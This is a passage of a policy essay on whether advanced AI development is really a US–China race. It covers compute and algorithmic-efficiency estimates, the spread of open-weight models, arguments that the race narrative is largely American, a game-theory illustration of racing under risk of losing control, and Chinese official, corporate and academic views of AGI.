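Much of the case for writing about two countries depends on it being hard for others to catch up. One objection is that any given capability quickly takes less compute to reproduce, so many countries will soon be able to do what only two can do today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes C operations to train today, an equally good model will take C/6<sup>t</sup> operations after t years.

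A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would need 10<sup>26</sup>/36 two years later, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is roughly a seventh of what GPT-4 needed. About 1,000 H100s could do this in under three months if they ran at 40% of their rated speed. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Multiplying by 28 gives between several million dollars and a few tens of millions, even if chips get no cheaper. Nearly any national government could pay that, as could a group of universities or a medium-sized company.

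The final training run is only part of the expense, though. A developer also pays for researchers and failed experiments, and it has to know the better algorithms, which leading companies try to keep secret. The sixfold rate may also not last. Still, there are other signs of the same trend. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American model that roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by cleaning and selecting the training data more carefully.

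Defenders of the two-country story reply that the leaders benefit from the same progress. After two years, a leader that still uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations gets what would once have taken 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. It uses 36 times as much compute as the newcomer, and efficiency gains don't reduce that ratio because they help both equally. The leader will probably use more compute, too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the leader's training runs grew at the same rate, it would be 225 times ahead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, so joining the frontier is getting more expensive even as it gets cheaper to match older frontier models.

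The rate at which algorithms improve can also be used to convert a difference in compute into a delay. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and algorithms take about 13 months to improve by a factor of seven, so China would be about 13 months behind. Europe, with its 5% share, would be about 18 months behind. These estimates are rough because they assume that each region devotes the same share of its compute to its best model, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Chinese companies are less than 13 months behind, partly because they distill American models and rent chips abroad. European developers could in principle do the same.

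Whether a delay of a year or so matters depends on how fast everything else happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows AGI by five months. In that time, sixfold annual algorithmic progress only about halves the compute needed, so a country that starts without a huge cluster still has no comparable model at the end. A writer using that timetable can safely ignore the followers. Over four years, the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model would come to need fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which a small company could afford. A scenario like *AI 2040*, which covers more than a decade, can treat the list of capable countries as fixed only if its treaty also keeps better algorithms from spreading.

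Countries can benefit without training a model, because they can download one. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The firms chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called their adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. If firms in the country with most of the world's compute find a second-best model good enough for much of their work, firms in Brazil or Indonesia probably will too.

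The supply of open models extends a little beyond the US and China. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost (The Rundown AI, 2026, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The best free models still come mostly from China, so this evidence also fits an account of two rival suppliers, like OpenAI's. But a supplier has less power over a customer who has already downloaded the model. The supply of chips may eventually widen in a similar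 way. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run some popular models, although Huawei's low output will limit how many it can export.

### Leading and mattering

The figures support the claim that only two countries can lead over the next few years, because other countries have too little compute and the cost of joining the frontier is growing. Many two-country scenarios also rely on the stronger claim that only two countries can matter, and the figures are weak evidence for that.

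Some effects of AI depend on being ahead of a rival. For example, a government that wants to break into the world's best-defended networks needs better models than the defenders have. Other effects depend only on reaching a certain level of capability. A model that is good enough to tutor children, run a tax office or help a terrorist make a pathogen can still do so after a better one is released elsewhere. Dozens of countries will have models above many such levels, and what their governments do with them could change the outcome even if none of these countries ever leads.

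The literature on the race itself offers a military example. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country with an enormous advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. The attacker could not test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, hide its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. His argument concerns a well-prepared nuclear state, which need not have a frontier model. If he is right, Russia might be able to block some of the futures in which *AI 2027* shows it as merely resentful.

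A country can also matter through what it supplies. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and look for the positions of 47 countries and territories. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the reverse pattern. Its own companies hold one position, while four are on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory proves that the government controls anything. A scenario writer who wants to give Vietnam a decision would have to show that its government could and would interrupt the work, and that nobody could replace the factories in time.

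## The case that the race is mainly an American account

China is better placed than any other country to compete with the United States to build superintelligence first. Most two-country scenarios assume that the Chinese government is trying to do so or soon will be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks and governance of frontier AI, argues that this assumption is false and comes almost entirely from the United States.

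### The argument and its forerunner

Ó hÉigeartaigh was already worried about talk of an AI race in 2017, when he and his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave wrote a short paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). They considered the dangers of a real race to develop AI and those of merely describing AI development as a race. They warned of developers cutting corners on safety and of a greater risk of conflict. They acknowledged that companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and that China had just announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI, but they wanted people to describe this competition in a way that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

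Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone much further. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 preprint that became a book chapter in 2026, he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this conclusion and largely accept it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

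*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reproduces more of his reasoning. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost all the people who promote the stronger versions of the race story are in the West, and these versions differ in important ways from how people in China describe AI. He says there is a race to AGI, but it is mostly between American companies.

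He doesn't deny that the two countries compete over AI, as they do over other technologies, but he disputes that both are pursuing what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI will eventually do most AI research, so even a small lead will keep growing, and the leader will then use its AI to develop weapons that could disarm every rival with little loss to itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI could one day give the leader a lasting advantage of this kind, so he disagrees with the race's promoters mainly about what China is doing.

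Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably insufficient step towards it. The country's leaders hadn't made AGI a national target, and their priority was to spread AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

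### How the American story grew

In 2017, Americans began to fear losing an AI race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the idea. That year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as about to enter a contest at least as consequential as the space race. A speaker on the podcast Computer Says Maybe recalls that Americans took the plan as evidence of a long-term strategy, although its implementation was far from centralised or smooth. The speaker blames this reading on the United States having too few people who knew AI and were independent of the industry, and too few who knew China at first hand.

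An American alternative at the time involved more countries. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, expected an AI arms race but said it was unlikely to be a contest between the United States and China. It predicted many arms races, involving many countries and sometimes violent groups, because AI is software with many uses.

The two-country version was more useful to companies. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal about Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites his notes for the hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Military suppliers also pointed to competition with China when they asked for more spending.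 The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and two of the companies that had pressed for an increase, Palantir and Scale AI, won large defence contracts.

Government officials later adopted a more ambitious version. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China analyst Paul Triolo, describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 narrowed to a concern about China, as officials came to fear that an authoritarian state might reach AGI first and use it to gain an unspecified advantage. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips. Transformer reports that senior officials became more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT a month later, and that many in Washington came to believe AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would allow whoever had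 it first to dominate.

The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than Chinese. That goal favors selling chips abroad, perhaps even to China, whereas the earlier version of the race was a reason to withhold them.

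Companies meanwhile cited the race to argue against domestic regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never took effect. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist for the ban as saying that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House that year and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that it says would help China.

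The story also shaped American policy toward other countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the Biden administration's diffusion rule limited access to American technology for countries around the world, and Abiri describes American pressure on allies to deregulate.

### Interest and sincerity

This history shows that many promoters of the race benefited from it, but it is harder to establish whether they believed what they said. The most direct evidence comes from 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one person's judgement of one pitch, but that person had heard the claim and had reason to look into it.

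Companies also use the race to justify different policies, which is suspicious. Anthropic cites China in arguing for tighter export controls, which would hold back its competitors. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, which would help Nvidia sell chips. Each company's view of what national security requires suits its business, so self-interest probably influences these views to some extent. Still, some of the arguments may be sound, and a chip seller and a model developer could honestly disagree.

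Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in companies that would profit from an AI boom. But someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 might invest the same way. Jason Matheny, whose work helped lead to the export controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford long before there was much money in it. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates are true believers.

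Money isn't the only explanation, since people with no financial stake could also absorb the arms-race story. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney argues that the story is deeply racialised and connects it with anti-Chinese rhetoric and the idea of a clash of civilisations.

Transformer's account is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author wrote the underlying research paper with him and two others. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy. Transformer discloses both connections. The shared funder gave it a reason to avoid criticizing those think tanks, which probably makes the criticism it did make more credible.

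### How a story about a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction matters because talk of a race can produce a real one. Rendall and colleagues think that China isn't obviously racing now but may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. They think the United States could then lose the race, provoke a war, or help create a system that nobody can control. Unlike the other two dangers, loss of control would also harm the winner.

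A two-player example shows how this changes the incentives. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Rendall and colleagues. They represent how good each outcome is for the United States, and China's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| The United States races, if the winner can control the AI | 4 | 1 |
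| The United States races, if the AI may escape control | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that China restrains itself. American restraint is then worth 3*p* on average. If the winner can control its AI, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is 1 more than restraint whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both countries race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote the "triple risk" paper with a third author, uses a matrix of this kind to set out the case for racing, which it rejects.

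Now suppose that the AI may escape control, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Racing is then worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, and restraint is worth 3*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Each government's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do.

In this version, a false story about China can become true if American officials act on it. Suppose they think that China is 80% likely to restrain itself. Their expected payoff is 2.4 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so they hold back. Lobbyists then persuade them that the probability is only 30%. The expected payoff from restraint falls to 0.9 and from racing to 1.3, so they race. Chinese officials see the American effort, become more pessimistic and race as well. The lobbyists now seem to have been right about China, and both countries are worse off.

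There is a little evidence that something like this could be happening. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance, came out in 2025 just as a large AI conference was taking place in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark, and it doesn't show that Chinese policy changed. Essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raise the same worry. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises them as saying that the arms-race framing is powerful more because it can fulfil itself than because it is accurate.

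The example also shows a limit of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. If racing alone has a payoff of 4, *p* makes no difference to the choice. An American who is confident of controlling superintelligence would want to race even if China had no interest in superintelligence, and only an agreement that both sides could enforce would change that. News that China isn't racing should matter most to people who doubt that the winner could stay in control.

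Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point that people can race furiously even when it isn't in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that another city is hurrying is a poor reason to want the biggest horse. Her analogy also casts doubt on a number in the right-hand column of the table, which makes racing better than restraint once China races. That ranking may be wrong if a second racer mainly adds another chance of disaster.

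Adding more players makes mutual restraint harder. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose restraint has a payoff of 3 only if every rival also holds back, and each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all four hold back is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. This is below one half, so racing becomes the better choice even though each rival is probably trustworthy. Few of those projects could get near the frontier today, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement between two governments would then not be enough.

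### Is China racing?

Several facts count against the claim that the race is almost entirely an American invention. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have similar ambitions. Amadori and colleagues also point to a state-backed investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and to reports that China told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States. Abiri finds competitive language at the top of the Chinese state. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the *People's Daily* as the "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers.

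These statements show that Chinese leaders see AI as an area of rivalry with other powers. Few of them are about superintelligence, the goal of the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction. The Chinese companies' ambitions are closer to that goal, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

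Even a correct description of Chinese intentions could soon be out of date. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI within about two years of ChatGPT's release, and within months a new administration had advisers who thought the idea of imminent AGI was a distraction. Beijing could change its mind as quickly, and outsiders might not know. Abiri warns that the Chinese government's internal debates are so opaque that scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive drafts of its rules.

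Some people think China's capability matters more than its intent. If a small lead could become permanent once AI does its own research, a China that is only months behind is a threat whatever its leaders want today. A Chinese company might also build such AI without a decision by the Chinese government, just as American companies are trying to do without a government project.

China's capability is a good reason for the United States to prepare, but it doesn't show that racing is the best preparation. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an advocate of racing has to believe that trying to build AI with a decisive strategic advantage is America's best option even after rivals react. A common defence is that China would race anyway. In the two-player example, this means that *p* is low and nothing America does can raise it. But if Chinese policy responds to American policy,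 treating China's capability as proof of its intent could bring about the race that Americans fear.

Some kinds of evidence would help to settle what China is doing.

| Evidence | Would suggest that China is racing | Would suggest that it isn't | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | The state gathers the best chips into one or two huge training projects | Chips stay spread among companies, mostly to serve customers | Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise compute |
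| Secrecy | Developers stop releasing their best models, and the state restricts researchers | Developers keep publishing model weights | Mixed: many open models, but also reported travel warnings |
| Official goals | Plans give AGI or superintelligence a deadline and a budget | Plans concentrate on industry and public services | One cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI in the latest five-year plan |
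| Response to offers | Beijing refuses inspections that Washington would also accept | Beijing accepts limits that others can check | Untested, though the two governments were considering talks in 2026 |

More Chinese data centres or better test scores would be weak evidence that China is racing, because a country that only wanted AI in its factories and hospitals would need them too. China could have a secret project, but one on the scale of frontier American projects would be hard to hide, because China has so little compute that its companies would notice the missing chips.

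By the same tests, the American government isn't clearly racing to superintelligence either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed that the first to reach superintelligence will rule the world. The companies fit the description much better, since they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI and their nearest rivals are mostly other American companies.

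## What Chinese officials, companies and writers expect of advanced AI

Chinese officials want AI agents and smart devices in almost universal use by 2030. Alibaba's chief executive expects machines to improve themselves and surpass people. A group of state-funded scientists thinks an AI has to operate in something like a real city before it can become generally intelligent. Philosophers in Shanghai are designing contracts between people and superintelligent machines. Few of these people focus mainly on competing with the United States.

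### Plans with dates

The State Council, China's cabinet, alarmed Washington with its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The cabinet called AI "a new focus of international competition". It also acknowledged that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents but lacked major original theory, high-end chips and enough first-rate researchers.

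Officials expected AI to improve medicine, education, pensions, courts and national defence. They also hoped it would detect changes in the public's mood early enough to keep society stable. None of these uses requires AI that is smarter than people. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), China's leaders at the time knew AI mainly through particular uses, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and industrial automation.

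The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, puts the adoption of AI first (State Council, 2025). Its main targets concern how widely people use smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

| By | 2017 plan | "AI Plus" policy of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
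| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | – |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; core industry above 400 billion yuan | – |
| 2027 | – | Adoption of smart devices and agents above 70% |
| 2030 | World's main centre of AI innovation; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | Adoption above 90%; AI a major source of growth |
| 2035 | – | A fully "intelligent economy and smart society" |

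The targets are as loose in the Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), as in the translation. It is unclear whether 70% refers to people, companies or devices, so officials could meet the target by counting generously. The technology writer Afra Wang, who spent five weeks in China that August and September, describes products that such a count might include in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025). They include an "AI" air conditioner that looked like any other and, at a government-led start-up centre in Shanghai, a smart mirror that checked whether visitors had put on their sunscreen evenly. Wang thought companies were using AI as a gimmick to satisfy policy directives and funding requirements.

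Local governments have their own versions of the targets. Chongqing's leaders copied the 90% figure into *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), the city's plan for 2026 to 2030, and added a target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

The national government published its own plan for those years, the 15th Five-Year Plan, in March 2026, alongside the premier's annual work report. Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026) emphasized the report's call for new forms of "smart economy", a first for a work report, though the State Council had already called for an intelligent economy in 2017. The head of China's planning agency cited a projection that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had set the same amount as a target for AI-related industries in 2017. The two figures may not cover the same businesses, but officials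 don't seem to have raised their economic hopes for AI much since ChatGPT appeared.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reviews all 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The planners want to monitor AI systems for risks throughout their life cycle, give early warning and prepare for emergencies, but the only dangers they name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Several passages deal with jobs. The planners intend to track AI's effect on employment, retrain workers and help people keep their jobs, and they count on AI to create new ones. If the government expected machines to do most human work by 2030, it would probably plan for more than retraining.

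### Six characters in the Five-Year Plan

The clause in the plan that has most interested foreigners calls for China to explore development paths for 通用人工智能, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI". Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) uses the first translation. A commenter in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), prefers the second. That reading makes the clause much less dramatic, because today's chatbots are already general-purpose in that they can do many kinds of task.

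Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by Kendra Schaefer, the consultancy's head of technology research, calls the new plan's mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document. But the same six-character term appears in the 2017 plan, in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. Either AGI has been a research topic in national policy since 2017 or the new clause means less than it seems to. Schaefer's reading of the verb "explore" is better supported. She takes it as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI.

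The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). It argues that AGI has been a goal since 2017 and that the Communist Party sees frontier research and wide adoption as two halves of one strategy. Beijing's city government helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020, and in 2023 it announced measures to pool computing power and explore new paths to AGI, including AI with bodies and AI modelled on the brain. Shanghai started a similar programme in April 2025, the same month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

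An institute and several years of city funding show that parts of the Chinese state take AGI research seriously. Some of Jamestown's other evidence is weaker. It cites competitions for applications of "general AI" in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, which attracted over 120 companies and over 300 project teams, but most of the entrants were surely building products with existing models. Jamestown also treats the adoption targets in "AI Plus" as targets for "applied AGI", a term the State Council didn't use. Matt Sheehan, whom Afra Wang quotes, observes that the policy doesn't cite AGI as the driver of the changes it describes and contains little about frontier development. The Chinese government seems to be funding research to keep AGI within reach while setting national targets that it could meet without AGI.

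Some Chinese commentators think frontier AI is no longer the main area of competition. In August 2026, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) wrote that global competition had shifted from technical performance to whole industrial ecosystems. Such a shift would also benefit China, which the newspaper conceded was still catching up in some technologies and short of computing power.

### Alibaba's three stages

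Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described a more radical future at the company's annual conference in Hangzhou in September 2025. Afra Wang, who published an English text of the speech, thought it was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Wu thought AGI was now inevitable and only the beginning, and he expected AI to reach superintelligence in three stages.

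In the first stage, AI learns from people by absorbing the knowledge they have put into text, and it acquires the ability to converse and reason. In the second, AI assists people by breaking a goal into steps, using software and other tools, and writing whatever code it needs. According to *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (Li, 2025), Wu placed the industry in the second stage.

Wu thought AI would need two breakthroughs to reach the third stage, in which it surpasses people. First, it would need direct access to data from the physical world. It now depends largely on what people have chosen to write down. A carmaker, for example, designs next year's model from customer surveys and internal discussions, and Wu expected a superintelligence with all the underlying data to design a far better car. Second, AI would have to learn by itself, building the systems for its own retraining and upgrading its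 own design. Each action would produce feedback and a small adjustment, and after millions of adjustments an early superintelligence would emerge.

Wu gave no dates for these stages, and he soon renamed them. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that by November he was calling them intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence. He also told his audience that the industry was entering the second stage and that AGI was already a reality, though six weeks earlier he had treated it as a certainty still to come. AI had not changed that much in six weeks, so he probably meant something different by AGI.

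*AI 2027* also depends on AI that improves itself, but mostly inside one company's data centres, where copies of a model do research at great speed. Wu's AI improves through contact with factories, vehicles and customers, which would favour a country with a large manufacturing sector. His speech doesn't describe a rival government or an AI that deceives its makers. He predicts that AI will take over up to 80% of people's routine tasks, cure diseases and perhaps make interstellar travel possible.

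Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has an obvious interest in this future. He used the speech to promote the company's plan to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. He also compared the output of AI models to electricity and predicted that Alibaba's "super AI cloud" would be one of only a few in the world. The sales pitch doesn't show that he was insincere, and the same is true of the American companies that talk of a race.

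DeepSeek's plans are harder to establish, and the best recent account is second-hand. It comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection about what its contributors heard around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the society, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. He says it intends to keep publishing its models' weights and is expanding beyond text to images and other kinds of data, which it considers necessary for AGI.

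Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Their definition is close to the one in Sarma and colleagues' RAND study, which is based on economically valuable work, so an American and a Chinese engineer could easily agree on whether AGI had arrived. They would be more likely to disagree about what comes next. Graylin heard in Shanghai that AGI would automate a great deal of work, while in *AI 2027* it leads within months to a superintelligence that decides everyone's future.

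### A city that teaches an AI

Some Chinese scientists doubt that a model can become generally intelligent from text and pictures alone. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to teach AI through a city of millions of people. The paper gives an American view and was written at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, partly to show Washington what it has to compete with. But it draws heavily on Chinese announcements and quotes them at length.

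In this approach, known as embodiment, an AI acts in a real or simulated environment and learns from what happens, whereas a large language model learns from a fixed body of data. Its most prominent advocate is Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and became the founding director of BIGAI, whose slogan is "small data, big tasks". Zhu wants to give an AI values that motivate it to explore, so that it can learn to do difficult things from little data.

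Wuhan has two projects of this kind. The first began in 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and one of the city's development zones agreed to spread AI through local industry. The city's AI computing centre hosts their model, Zidong Taichu, and was reportedly serving 300 companies by September 2024. The second is a "large-scale social simulator", which a Peking University institute has been building since 2022 with Zhu as chief scientist. Its developers use data on individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual society of millions of people. A city government could test a policy on this society and observe the long-term effects. Zhu has also suggested using the simulator to monitor the population's movements.

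Hannas and colleagues see the two projects as parts of one loop. AI helps run the city, and life in the city supplies better data than the internet does. With that data, the AI becomes more capable and runs more of the city. They expect its built-in values to include the Communist Party's, so that it would supervise people while learning from them. If the loop works, its backers hope to extend it to the rest of China.

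It is much less certain that the project will work. Official announcements are good evidence of what the developers want, but not evidence that a simulated city makes an AI more intelligent. The project's computing power is also modest. The AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in 2024, and an Nvidia H100 provides about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training. If the centre's figure is for the same precision, its capacity equals about 400 H100s. No developer could train a frontier model on that today, so the project depends on Zhu being right that an AI can learn big tasks from small data.

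Embodied AI has official support well beyond Wuhan. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati, an analyst at the German institute MERICS, expects planners to bet heavily on robots but warns that their enthusiasm doesn't guarantee results. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026, but Unitree, one of the best known, made only about 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025 and still assembles its robots mostly by hand. Graylin thinks Americans underestimate China's advantage in robot hardware, but that weak software limits what the robots can do.

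### Who worries about losing control

The Asia Society's contributors left the same conference with different impressions of Chinese AI safety. Graylin found that laboratories treated safety as regulatory compliance, and that regulators focused mainly on politically sensitive content. Hardly any laboratory prioritized the danger of losing control of AI. Several people told him that American chip controls made matters worse, because companies short of computing power cut back on testing.

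But Paul Triolo, another contributor, thought Xi's remarks on safety at the conference were groundbreaking, and he described a growing network of organisations that evaluate advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself, has built a system for testing other models on hundreds of benchmarks. In Beijing, a group led by the scientist Zeng Yi studies what might go wrong when AI acts autonomously, does scientific research or controls a robot, including threats to humanity's existence. It has built a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench that covers some of these risks.

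Both men could be right, because Graylin was writing mostly about companies and regulators and Triolo mostly about research institutes. But the institutes have limited power. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand to see a company's model before release, or that a bad result would stop the release.

Chinese academics also disagree about whether superintelligence deserves serious study. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, mentions colleagues who dismiss it as industry jargon or entertainment. Yang replies in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026) that this attitude distracts people from what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

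His own proposal is in Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan report for the Shanghai conference. They argue that superintelligence would change the whole environment in which people live, so governments couldn't manage it by sorting products into risk classes, as the European Union does. They want people and machines to make "intelligent contracts". Software would monitor ethical friction between the two sides and suspend a decision when they conflict, so that people could deliberate and decide. It would use a logic with four truth values (such logics usually add "both" and "neither" to true and false), so it wouldn't have to force a yes or no answer.

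Yang and colleagues recognise that older kinds of contract could break down, because states formed alliances out of need and could leave once they grew strong enough. They hope that a contract with a more positive basis would last longer. But a superintelligence could also be strong enough to leave, and it's hard to see what would hold it to a decision that people made against its wishes.

*从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a discussion note from ShanghaiTech University that draws on research from Google DeepMind, describes a single, instantaneous intelligence explosion as unlikely. It predicts a series of breakthroughs, driven by AI itself, that would keep changing society. Computing power and better algorithms would speed this up, while data shortages, energy limits and the difficulty of abstract thought would slow it down.

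### An organisation for everyone else

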